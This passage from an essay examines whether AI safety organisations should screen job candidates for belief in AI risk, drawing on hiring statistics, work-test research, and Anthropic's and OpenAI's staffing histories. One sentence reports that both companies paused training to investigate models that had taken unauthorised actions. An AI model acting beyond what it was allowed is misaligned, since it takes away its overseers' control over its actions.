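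The pool may be different for non-research roles. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. An office manager may therefore be more wary of AI than a researcher, though people who are wary of AI don't necessarily expect a catastrophe.

### What a smaller pool does to the quality of hires

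Losing half of the applicants doesn't halve the quality of the people hired, because an employer with many candidates can still find good ones among those who remain. Suppose an employer wants to hire 50 people from 10,000 candidates and picks them with a structured interview, whose average validity for performance is 0.42. It hires the top 0.5%, who score 2.89 standard deviations above average on the interview. The expected gain in performance is

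0.42 × 2.89 = 1.21 standard deviations

Now suppose it first keeps only the 10% of candidates who fit its values best. Fit has a validity of about 0.15, so this step adds a little by itself:

0.15 × 1.755 = 0.26

The employer then has to hire 50 of the remaining 1,000, or the top 5%, whose average score is 2.06:

0.42 × 2.06 = 0.87

The total is 1.13. The employer has thrown away 90% of its candidates and lost only 0.08 standard deviations of performance.

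With 500 candidates, the same filter leaves exactly 50 people, and the employer has to hire them all. The skill interview then adds nothing, and the expected gain drops from 0.74 to 0.26. The average hire performs like an applicant at about the 60th percentile instead of the 77th. A milder filter that keeps the better-fitting half does little harm in either case:

| How the employer uses fit | 50 hires from 10,000 | 50 hires from 500 |
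|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| Keeps the best half | 1.24 | 0.71 |
| Keeps the best 10% | 1.13 | 0.26 |
| Adds it to the skill score, weighted by validity | 1.29 | 0.78 |

The loss from filtering depends on how many candidates there are per job and how strict the filter is. On these figures, keeping the best-fitting half improves performance only if there are more than about 30 candidates per job. Keeping the best-fitting 10% improves it only with about 4,000 per job, which few employers will ever have.

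The last row shows that much of the harm comes from using fit as a cut-off. An employer that adds a few points for fit can still hire an outstanding candidate who falls slightly short on it, whereas a requirement would rule that candidate out.

If one standard deviation of performance is worth $80,000 a year, as assumed earlier, the strict filter costs about $340,000 a year across all 50 hires for the employer with 10,000 candidates, and about $1.9 million a year for the employer with 500. The first employer might accept that cost to avoid one disastrous departure.

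Several of the assumptions favour the filter. Using the uncorrected validity for fit, 0.12, instead of 0.15 lowers the total for the strict filter with 10,000 candidates from 1.13 to 1.08. More importantly, the 0.15 is for ordinary work values, and AI-risk belief may not predict performance at all. If it doesn't, keeping the most worried 10% would reduce the gain to 0.87 with 10,000 candidates and to zero with 500, no better than hiring at random.

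The calculation also treats skill and fit as unrelated, though the evidence on this is thin and mixed. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to researchers' estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so a belief requirement may not disproportionately exclude senior people. But the most worried experts in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. If worried candidates are slightly less skilled on average, a belief requirement will both shrink the pool and lower its average skill.

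Bell curves may not describe the very best researchers either. If a handful of people are many times more productive than the rest, losing one of them matters more than the formula implies. The formula could also understate the filter's benefits, because it counts only performance and leaves out any improvement in retention and any harm that the filter prevents after people leave.

### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

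AI safety organisations report that they have many applicants but too few staff. In interviews in 2026, seven organisation leaders and recruiters and 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field described jobs that attract hundreds of applications but stay unfilled for months. One organisation received 670 applications for a job running special projects.

Many of the applications are worthless, so a figure of 670 applicants per job doesn't show that an employer could filter out half of them and still have enough good candidates. Recruiters complained of applications written by AI, and one had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own résumés. A better measure of the pool came from a hiring manager who routinely finds at least 20 people per round who look ready for the next stage.

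With 20 good candidates for one job, keeping the best-fitting half reduces the expected gain only from 0.78 to 0.76, but keeping the two best-fitting reduces it to 0.48. These figures assume that the 20 differ in skill as much as ordinary applicants do. This overstates their differences, because the employer has already removed the weakest.

For specialist jobs, the main danger is that nobody passes. Suppose five qualified people apply and each has a one in ten chance of meeting the belief requirement. The employer will have nobody to hire 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each has an even chance, that happens 3% of the time. A strict requirement could therefore explain why some posts stay empty, even at organisations with hundreds of applicants.

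However, there are other explanations. Some employers say they would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others found job descriptions that combined several roles or used terms that specialists from other industries wouldn't think to search for.

Most of the 18 applicants interviewed already believed in AI risk. Concern about catastrophic risk was among their main reasons for applying, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to do so. Even so, seven eventually felt they couldn't keep trying. Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring in the field, so they are probably more committed than typical applicants. But their experience suggests that employers lose some people who are worried about AI risk by failing to recognise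 them. Several people told one public health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government staff are too rigid for AI safety, an objection unrelated to her beliefs about AI.

An employer could measure the effect of a belief requirement on its own hiring by testing skills first, then counting how many of the candidates who pass are rejected only for their beliefs. If 2 out of 20 are rejected, the requirement lowers performance by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. If 15 are rejected, it lowers performance by about 0.30, and the employer should ask whether the job needs the belief.

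## Whether paid work tests and trials can replace values interviews

An employer could watch candidates work instead of asking them what they believe. In a work test, candidates do a sample of the job's real tasks, often for pay, and the employer grades it. In a work trial, they are paid to do the job for days to months before any permanent offer. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours says in *High-impact roles hire differently* that nearly all the employers whose jobs it recommends use work tests. Most seem to use them alongside interviews. METR tells applicants to expect some or all of a code screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial.

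### How to build a test

Suppose a nonprofit wants to hire a researcher to look for hidden flaws in AI models. It picks a real task from the previous month, reading the records of 30 safety tests and recommending, in one page, which results deserve another week of work. Every candidate gets the same files, three hours and $150. A colleague who won't be grading replaces the candidates' names with numbers. Two graders then score each answer separately, using a guide they wrote before seeing any answers. Under that guide, they might give two points for noticing that one record contradicts the summary, and none for a recommendation without reasons.

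Most of these steps remove an advantage unrelated to the job. Without a time limit, people with free weekends can put in more hours than people with small children. Without pay, some candidates can't afford to take part. Graders who see names may favour people they know.

The second grader makes the scores more consistent. If two graders' scores correlate at r, the reliability of their average is

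2r / (1 + r)

If two graders' scores correlate at 0.6 (an invented figure), the average of their scores has a reliability of 0.75. Validity rises with the square root of reliability, so a test with a validity of 0.30 with one grader would reach about 0.34 with two.

Tristan Hume designed a take-home test for engineers who make Anthropic's models run faster. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), he advises against tests that depend on a single insight, because they leave too much to luck. He also says a test should be deep enough that even strong candidates don't finish, and should not require narrow expertise that people could learn on the job.

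A new alignment research team at Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, used much the same method to hire seven researchers. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) reports that the team paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal. Applicants had to explain a gap in AI safety research, how they would approach it and how they would spread the results. The team graded the proposals anonymously. Andrew Draganov, who leads the team's research, thinks the test and references alone would have measured raw research ability about as well as the whole process did. He used the interviews mostly to check for fit. The team was only a few months old when he wrote this, so he had seen little of the new researchers' work.

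### Open Philanthropy's year of recruiting

In 2018 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, sought research analysts to evaluate its past grants and examine the reasoning behind its priorities. The search ran from February to December, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led the search, describes a résumé screen followed by three paid remote work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial. Trial participants received a salary, health insurance and help with housing, and those who weren't offered a job at the end received three months' severance.

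| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Very strong résumé and apparent alignment with the mission | More than 100 |
| Best performers on the work tests | 58 |
| Invited to the trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Hired after the trial | 4 |
| Hired without a trial, for outstanding work tests | 1 |

Some of the tests came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. Staff found these fair and informative but not much like the job. They also wrote a new test that simulated evaluating a grant. It was closer to the job but may have given too much credit to people who already knew particular ideas.

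Nearly everyone on the trial evaluated the impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare program and did at least one project suited to their own strengths. In most cases, staff could not tell who would do well until about two months in. Muehlhauser doubted that they could tell in less than four to six weeks, even with a better process. Judging people was hard partly because Open Philanthropy had done little of this work before, so it had no finished examples to show them and no settled idea of what good work looked like. The trial was also more stressful than staff had expected. Muehlhauser concluded that they were unlikely to run another on that scale soon.

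Trials for better-defined jobs might need less time. A manager can probably tell within two weeks whether an accountant closes the books correctly. But much AI safety research is as new as Open Philanthropy's work was, so a trial of a few days would show little about how well a researcher will do.

Open Philanthropy's recruitment is weak evidence on whether a trial can replace a values screen. More than a hundred strong applicants already seemed to share the mission, so staff mainly needed a way to choose among them. Muehlhauser thought Open Philanthropy was short of training materials and ways to assess people rather than talent. Blind grading also could not change who had applied. Of the 58 best performers, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach.

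### How well a sample of work predicts the rest

The main review of work tests is Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*. It includes only tests in which people do the job's tasks, not ones where they describe what they would do. The average correlation with job performance was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for errors in measuring performance. An influential 1984 review had reported a correlation of 0.54.

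Hiring the top 10% of applicants on a work test would raise performance by about 0.58 standard deviations. Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews do slightly better, so an employer that wants only to predict performance has no strong reason to prefer a work test to a well-run interview about the job.

The evidence on work tests has gaps. Only one of the correlations came from job applicants, and the rest came from existing staff. Job complexity made no clear difference, though most of the jobs studied are probably easier to sample in a test than research is. Adding a work test to a test of general mental ability raised validity by only 0.06, half as much as earlier research had suggested.

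Roth, Bobko and McFarland also found six results in which the people judging performance had known the test scores or given the test. The average correlation in those cases was 0.69, more than twice as high as in the sound studies. Employers who judge a test by how their hires turn out may overrate it for the same reason. Hume considers Anthropic's test predictive because the top scorer in an early group went on to do excellent work, but Hume knew that person's score. It would be fairer to have the work judged by a manager who had never seen the score.

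Small organisations can rarely make such a check. A commenter on *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, which is about hiring at the Effective Altruism Foundation, reports how scores on a mental ability test correlated with the rest of the selection process. The correlation was 0.79 among four candidates for an operations job and 0.19 among six candidates for a research job. With so few candidates, a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

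### When managers won't say no

There is less research on trials. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the validity of a job tryout at 0.44. In a tryout, an employer hires people with little screening, watches them for six to eight months and dismisses those who fall short. The figure comes from the same 1984 review that overestimated the validity of work tests, so it may be too high as well. A trial at the end of a long selection process may also predict performance less well, because the people who reach it are more alike.

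Schmidt and Hunter add that supervisors dislike dismissing people and often lower their standards to avoid it. The US civil service has this problem. New federal employees are normally on probation for their first year, when their agency can easily remove them. In *The Probationary Period* (2005), the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears federal employees' appeals, found that only 1.6% lost their jobs during probation. Yet 43% of the supervisors it surveyed had seen poor performance from at least one new employee in the past three years.

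The Board also asked supervisors whether they would choose the same person again. Among those who would not, 52% still expected to keep the person after probation. This group was small, at most about 60 of the 575 who answered. Some said they feared losing the position altogether if they dismissed anyone.

The Board recommended that employment end automatically after probation unless the agency certifies that the new employee is an asset. Nearly 70% of supervisors thought they should have to certify an employee's value, and only 5% preferred to let probation turn into permanent employment by default. A safety organisation could do the same by setting an end date for the trial and requiring a written case for each offer. Open Philanthropy's severance pay may also have helped, since it is easier to turn people down when they will receive three months' pay.

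### What a trial shows about commitment

A values interviewer might ask what a candidate would do if a safety problem threatened a deadline. During a trial, the candidate may actually face that conflict. Suppose the security engineer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand is in the sixth week of a trial. The day before a partner needs confidential test results, she discovers that far too many people can open the files. She tells her manager and asks for a day's delay. The manager thinks the risk is small and wants to go ahead.

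By the end of the day, the manager knows how the engineer delivers bad news, how she argues, and what she does if she loses the argument, without having to ask her about extinction. She might accept the decision and record her objection, or she might delay the release without telling anyone.

An employer can make such moments more likely by giving trial candidates real projects with real deadlines and asking them to criticise a plan their manager supports. It should not invent an emergency, because candidates who later learned of the trick would have good reason to distrust the employer and would warn others.

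A work test of a few hours shows less of this. 80,000 Hours tells candidates that employers want to see how they set priorities, whether they notice missing information and whether they admit the drawbacks of their favourite idea. A candidate can show all of these reasoning habits without caring about the mission.

Tests do, however, help candidates judge their own interest. The 80,000 Hours guide's writer once withdrew from a five-hour editing test for another organisation after an hour of work brought on a headache and a sense of dread. Someone who finds four hours of reading safety records unbearable might also withdraw, which would spare both sides a bad match. But people can find work dull despite believing in its purpose, or enjoy it without that belief.

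The harder problem is that people behave differently when a job depends on it. Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, followed 858 new employees at a large Italian bank. For the first 12 weeks the bank could dismiss them at will, and after that the law made dismissal very difficult. The employees missed 0.68% of their working time during probation and 1.50% afterwards, equivalent to 1.6 and 3.6 days in a 240-day working year.

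Riphahn and Ichino (2005) point out in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* that absence jumped as soon as probation ended, so the employees were unlikely to have been gradually picking up bad habits from colleagues. Some of the extra absence may have been sensible, since people on probation might come to work when they are ill. Absence is also a crude measure of effort, and most of these employees were hardly ever absent during or after probation. Still, attendance during the three months of probation overstated later attendance, even though attendance is easy to observe.

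This limits how well a trial can address the argument that safety organisations need committed staff. That argument is about research that managers can't check, and people on trial know that someone is checking. If half the candidates were committed, and 90% of them and 75% of the others behaved well for a three-month trial, only about 55% of those who passed would be committed.

References "can mimic a longer trial", according to the same comments on the Effective Altruism Foundation's hiring, because former colleagues have seen the candidate in ordinary working conditions. Someone who worked with the candidate for five years has also seen how they behave after probation.

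None of these methods shows what someone will do years later with a lot of money at stake. A candidate who behaves badly during a trial usually gains an easier week at most, and risks losing a job offer. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw just before their company goes public might risk millions of dollars by reporting it. A trial at Epoch AI would not have predicted the founding of Mechanize either, because the founders could start it without being careless or dishonest researchers.

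An employer can't observe behaviour under such temptation in a values interview either, so this is no reason to prefer one. But an interview does let the employer ask directly about plans and disagreements that might never come up in three months of work, such as Matthew Barnett's views on speeding up AI. 80,000 Hours gives a similar reason for wanting mission alignment in small organisations, where new staff can quickly gain the power to make decisions.

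A work test and references could replace the values interview at little risk for a payroll specialist or an infrastructure engineer, whose results a manager can inspect. They could also replace the questions about reasoning and past conduct for a researcher whose failures might stay hidden for years, but the employer would still want a frank conversation about what the candidate hopes to do with the job.

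### What trials cost, and who can take one

Trials are expensive. Open Philanthropy paid 12 people three months' salary each, or 36 months in total. If all eight who were not hired received severance, that adds another 24 months. Open Philanthropy would then have spent 60 months of salary to hire four people after the trial, or 15 months per hire, not counting housing or the time staff spent on supervision. It did get some useful work in return.

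Work tests are far cheaper than trials. Arcadia Impact spent about $10,000 on work tests to make seven hires, plus the time it took to grade 50 proposals. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate, used both a test and a trial to hire a research communicator. According to *Hiring retrospective*, 24 of about 145 applicants took a test of about two hours, and five of them did an 11-hour trial. The two stages took candidates about 103 hours in total.

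Trials burden candidates in other ways too. Only four of the 12 people on Open Philanthropy's trial ended up with a job there, so anyone who resigned to take part took a large risk, even with severance. Muehlhauser found it reassuring that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew during the process, but people who could not leave a job for three months may never have applied.

Visa requirements exclude other candidates from trials. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants, and 30% of the 58 best performers, would have needed a visa to work in the United States, and in 2018 the organisation found visas fairly difficult to get. A foreign engineer whose visa depends on her present employer may lose the right to stay in the country if she resigns for a trial and is not hired. A remote test avoids this problem, and an employer could hire her based on the result, as Open Philanthropy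 did with its best performer.

### Tests that AI can pass

A newer weakness of remote tests is that AI can now do many of them. Anthropic has used the test Hume designed since early 2024, and more than 1,000 people have taken it. Candidates have to make a program run faster on a simulated AI chip, and they may use AI because engineers do so at work. The test helped Anthropic find people with little on their résumés, including several of its best performance engineers, who came straight from undergraduate degrees.

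By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of the human applicants within the four-hour limit. Hume started a second version of the test at the point where the model began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. This worked for several months. Then an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in less than an hour and matched the best human score by the end of the two hours. The person with that score had used a lot of help from an older Claude.

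Hume rejected colleagues' suggestion to ban AI because a ban would be hard to enforce and he wanted candidates to show what they could add when AI was available. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude could alone. But candidates spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, so they would always be trying to catch up with the model, and their best strategy might be to sit back and watch it work.

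Hume next tried a harder problem from his own work at Anthropic, and Claude solved that too, probably because its training data covered similar problems that many engineers had struggled with. The third version consists of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language. Opus 4.5 failed these, and early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. The puzzles don't look much like the job, but Hume writes that realistic tests may no longer be an option.

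The loss of realism matters because the research on work tests covers tests that resemble the job. Nobody knows yet whether puzzles chosen because an AI model fails them predict performance equally well. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Hume wrote, so the third version may no longer work either.

In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on Anthropic's Claude apps, dropped the coding interview for his team because Claude did better than most candidates, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). He had not settled on a replacement, and was looking through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that showed taste and principled thinking. Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, told him she would rather watch candidates work with AI coding agents.

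VnExpress' *Startup bỏ kiểm tra tuyển dụng tại nhà* (2026) reports that the American startup Warp replaced take-home tests with in-person interviews because candidates who relied on AI kept submitting identical work. A test cannot predict who will do the job well if everyone hands in the same answer, however realistic the task is. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) describes a British survey in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment, though this includes offences other than unauthorised AI use, and a single suspicion may have been enough to count.

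Employers have responded in two main ways, and the first is to supervise the test. In an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the jobs site ZipRecruiter, cited by TechSpot, around 70% had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions. This makes cheating harder, but candidates lose the quiet and familiar tools that made take-home tests realistic, and those who live far away have to travel. Other employers test how well candidates use AI, even for jobs outside technology, according to The Irish Times' *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (2026). Anthropic does some of each, since it tells candidates to do take-home tests without Claude unless it says otherwise.

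For research jobs, an employer could test candidates' judgement about which problems are worth solving, for example by asking for a research proposal. Draganov thinks a proposal reflects what the work is like now that AI writes much of the code. AI can write proposals too, but graders can look for what the candidate added. 80,000 Hours warns that barely edited AI answers make a poor impression for this reason, even where the rules allow AI.

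Work tests that ask for judgement can still screen candidates for their beliefs. If a test asks candidates to explain the most important gap in AI safety research, a grader who fears extinction may give low marks to a sceptic who chooses fraud or cyberattacks, even if the candidate's name is hidden. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's new test may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Employers could avoid this by choosing the problem themselves, giving every candidate the same background reading, and grading only how candidates would investigate the problem.

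## What screening does to an organisation over time

The people an employer hires this year will interview next year's applicants, and some of them will leave. A screen that slightly changes one round of hiring can therefore change an organisation a great deal over ten years. Supporters of screening expect it to preserve the mission as the staff grows, while critics expect it to produce a staff who think alike. Both predictions assume that the screen makes staff more similar, so evidence that it doesn't would count against both.

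### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a theory of how organisations become uniform. People apply to organisations whose values they share (attraction), employers hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Each round makes the staff more alike. According to Billsberry (2003), in *The Role of Person-Organisation Fit in Attraction and Selection Decisions*, Schneider expected such organisations to become ingrown and resistant to change, and used the phrase "organisational dry rot".

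Most tests of the theory have measured personality. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues analysed questionnaires from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that personality differed between organisations. A later paper, *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, reports that a manager's organisation accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, or 16% after allowing for differences between industries. Most of the variation was therefore among managers in the same organisation.

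The later paper covered 2,745 managers at 165 organisations in 30 European countries. Personality again differed between organisations, but agreement among managers within the same organisation was only 10–39%, compared with 56–68% within the same country. The paper concluded that the warnings about uniformity had been unnecessary.

Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*. They found that people in the same organisation had similar personalities, as did people in the same occupation. A safety organisation staffed mostly by machine learning researchers might therefore be fairly uniform in personality even if it never asked applicants about their beliefs.

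The evidence for attraction is weak. *ASA theory* (Billsberry, 2004) compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of people looking for similar work at the same time. The applicants' values matched the companies' no better than the other job seekers' did. Applicants seemed to choose a type of work rather than a company. This may not apply to AI safety, since few people join a utility for its values, while many apply to safety organisations because they are worried about AI.

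Selection has more support. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) tracked personality over time, which earlier tests had not done, and found that selection did the most to make staff within an organisation alike. Billsberry's earlier study found that candidates' similarity to existing staff was a better predictor of who got hired than their match with the organisation. If that holds for values interviews, interviewers who think they are protecting the mission may be choosing people like themselves.

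The evidence conflicts on whether people who differ from their colleagues are more likely to leave. Billsberry describes a study of 939 executives in the top teams of 93 American banks and financial companies. Those who differed most from their colleagues in age, education and experience were the most likely to leave. But *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between similarity in personality and leaving.

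None of these studies measured beliefs about AI, which change more easily than personality. Staff can also become more alike after they join, because, as *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, 2025) notes, work shapes people. This could happen at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei talks to the company for an hour every two weeks about subjects such as strategy and geopolitics, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If a survey found that nearly everyone at Anthropic feared AI, it would not show whether the hiring interviews or the talks were responsible.

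### Why fast growth weakens the effect

This example uses invented figures to show how screening and resignations combine. Suppose 40% of applicants believe in AI risk, and the employer hires 60% of these believers and 30% of the others. Of every 100 applicants, it hires 24 believers and 18 others, so 57% of hires are believers. Each year, 10% of the believers on the staff and 25% of the others leave.

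Suppose the organisation hires 100 people a year, 57 of them believers. The number of believers levels off at 570, when 57 leave each year, and the number of others levels off at 172, when 43 leave each year. Believers then make up 77% of the staff.

In a growing organisation, recent hires make up more of the staff, so resignations have had less time to change the mix. The share of believers settles at a level given by

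odds among staff = odds among hires × (g + others' leaving rate) / (g + believers' leaving rate)

where g is the yearly growth rate, which is 0 at constant size and 1 if the staff doubles every year. The odds that a hire is a believer are 57 to 43, or 1.33. For an organisation that doubles yearly, the odds among staff are 1.33 × 1.25 / 1.10, or 1.52, which is a share of 60%. The same formula gives the results without a screen:

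| Share of staff who are believers | Constant size | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| No screen (40% of hires are believers) | 63% | 43% |
| With the screen (57% of hires are believers) | 77% | 60% |

If an organisation stays the same size, believers become a majority even without a screen, because the others leave faster. If it doubles every year, resignations add only about three percentage points to believers' share of staff, and the mix depends almost entirely on hiring.

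The change is also slow. An organisation of constant size that starts with 57% believers takes five years to reach 70%. If believers and others left at more similar rates, as the weaker of the two published links between fit and retention implies, believers would eventually make up about 67% of the staff instead of 77%.

A fast-growing employer needs a very accurate interview to keep a strong majority of believers on its staff. To stay at 90% believers while doubling in size every year, the employer in the example would have to hire 60% of the believers who apply but only 5% of other applicants. Its interviewers are unlikely to manage that if they can't tell sincere belief from rehearsed answers.

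Critics of screening should worry most about organisations that have stopped growing. If 77% of staff believe in AI risk, a randomly chosen team of five has a 27% chance of including no sceptics. If 90% do, the chance is 59%. Real teams are not chosen at random, so a research group could have no sceptics because they all work in finance.

### Start-ups that hired for cultural fit

The best-known evidence on how hiring for fit affects whole companies comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. A team led by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton tracked 167 young technology companies in Silicon Valley from 1994, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*. The team deliberately included more of the larger and younger companies, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the project.

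The researchers sorted companies into models by what tied employees to the company, how it controlled their work and what it looked for in new staff. Companies with a "commitment" model hired for cultural fit, those with an "engineering" model for skill and those with a "star" model for potential. The researchers also identified bureaucratic and autocratic models.

STVP's *Hire for culture fit or add* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship centre, reports that none of the companies that hired for cultural fit failed, and that they were more likely than the others to list on the stock market. But the researchers divided 167 companies among several models, so this group may have been small enough to avoid failure by chance. For illustration, if it had 20 companies, each with a 10% chance of failing, all 20 would survive about 12% of the time.

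*Hiring for Fit Gets You to IPO* (Walk, 2015) reports that after the companies went public, the commitment companies began to lag and the star companies, which hired for potential, did best. Hunter Walk, an investor, blames groupthink in companies that have become too sure of who they are. The star companies may also have done best because more of them failed before they could list, which would have left only unusually strong ones.

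The results also can't separate the effect of hiring from the effects of everything else the commitment companies did. Burton and O'Reilly examined the values start-up leaders expressed and how their companies managed staff. Both were associated with more stock market listings and fewer failures, and each tended to strengthen the other's effect, so a company that copied the interviews but treated its staff badly might gain nothing.

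The project's findings give employers a reason to be careful about changing their employment model. In a company's first decade, this change was more disruptive than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007). But struggling companies may have been the most likely to make this change, which would make it look more harmful than it was.

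For a safety organisation, the larger problem is that the study measured survival and financial success. An organisation founded to prevent catastrophe could survive and list on the stock market while abandoning its purpose. Critics of Anthropic think it has abandoned its purpose.

### Anthropic's growth and its critics

Anthropic has grown much faster than the doubling organisation in the example. It had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 300 by late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. In November 2024 Dario Amodei said the company had deliberately slowed hiring after reaching about 950 employees, to maintain quality, Contrary Research reports. But it then grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its stock market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue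 per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

The staff grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Even if everyone from 2024 had stayed, they would be only 18% of the present staff. If all 940 of them were believers and 57% of later hires were, as in the example, the share of believers would have fallen from 100% to about 65% in 21 months without anyone leaving or changing their mind.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Fortune that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five anonymous sources can't show how common the problem is, but Amodei himself is worried that people are joining for the wrong reasons, according to Mills.

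In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his view, staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but staff at Anthropic understood the risks well and were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic staff believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

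Two colleagues who stayed publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees at AI companies are more worried the more senior they are.

If Coxon is right, Anthropic has preserved belief in the danger better than its critics might expect, at least among researchers. Screening may have helped, but there are other explanations. Senior staff tend to have joined earlier, when more recruits came from the safety community, and they may have seen more evidence of what the models can do. Marks was writing about AI developers in general, so the pattern may also exist at companies that don't screen for belief.

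Critics care more about what Anthropic does. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge not to train models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate, citing competitive pressure and a lack of regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that critics have suggested this moved the company away from its founding safety-first identity.

An Anthropic spokesperson, asked about such criticism, told Fortune that the company remains true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". The spokesperson said Anthropic wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. On this view, if Anthropic alone stopped, less careful companies would lead. The argument depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and whether they follow its example, and a values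 interview can't settle either question.

### Whether worried staff restrain their leaders

People who want staff to share the mission hope those staff will object if leaders abandon it. At Anthropic, employees have little formal power to act on such an objection. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that will generally elect most of the board, and a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Other employees receive stock that lets them vote only on limited matters. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees need the founders' support to do this, so it gives them no way to resist the founders.

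Employees have more informal power than formal power, because the company depends on people who could easily work elsewhere. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from staff at leading AI companies, had more than 1,300 signatures by September. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions, which Nolan describes as partly a response to staff concerns. This is the best sign that worried staff can influence leaders, but it is weak evidence for Anthropic's way of hiring because OpenAI did the same. The pauses were also limited, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down by itself.

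OpenAI's history shows that staff can have more power than the board and can use it against caution. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and they got him reinstated within days.

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike soon joined Anthropic. Several other safety researchers left OpenAI that year. The departures drew public attention to the company's conduct but did not stop it from developing more powerful models.

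Protest resignations also change who remains. Suppose the leaving rates in the earlier example were reversed, so that 25% of believers and 10% of the others left each year. With no screen and a staff of constant size, the share of believers would fall from 40% to 21%. The effect at OpenAI was probably smaller because it was growing quickly. But an organisation that repeatedly drives out its worried staff loses the people most likely to object next time. When they join a rival, the two organisations also become more different.

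Belief in AI risk did not stop either company from building more powerful AI, and at Anthropic it may have given staff a reason to continue. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if Anthropic leads and 30% if a less careful rival does. She could fear AI more than nearly anyone and still think it her duty to help Anthropic win. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, found this pattern suspicious. He said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

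Staff belief may have had effects that outsiders seldom hear about, because leaders may avoid decisions they know their staff would resist. A fair test would compare what leaders proposed with what they did after staff objected, but neither company has published such a record.

### How far believers disagree

Filan made his comparison in one of 17 interviews that Euan McLean conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 for FAR AI, a safety research organisation. Everyone McLean interviewed at least partly accepted that AI poses an existential risk. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, found more disagreement among them than he had expected:

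| Subject | One view | The opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI is a likely form of disaster | 7 accepted this to some degree | 2 disputed it |
| Safety advocates should promote regulation | 7 emphasised it | 2 were unenthusiastic |
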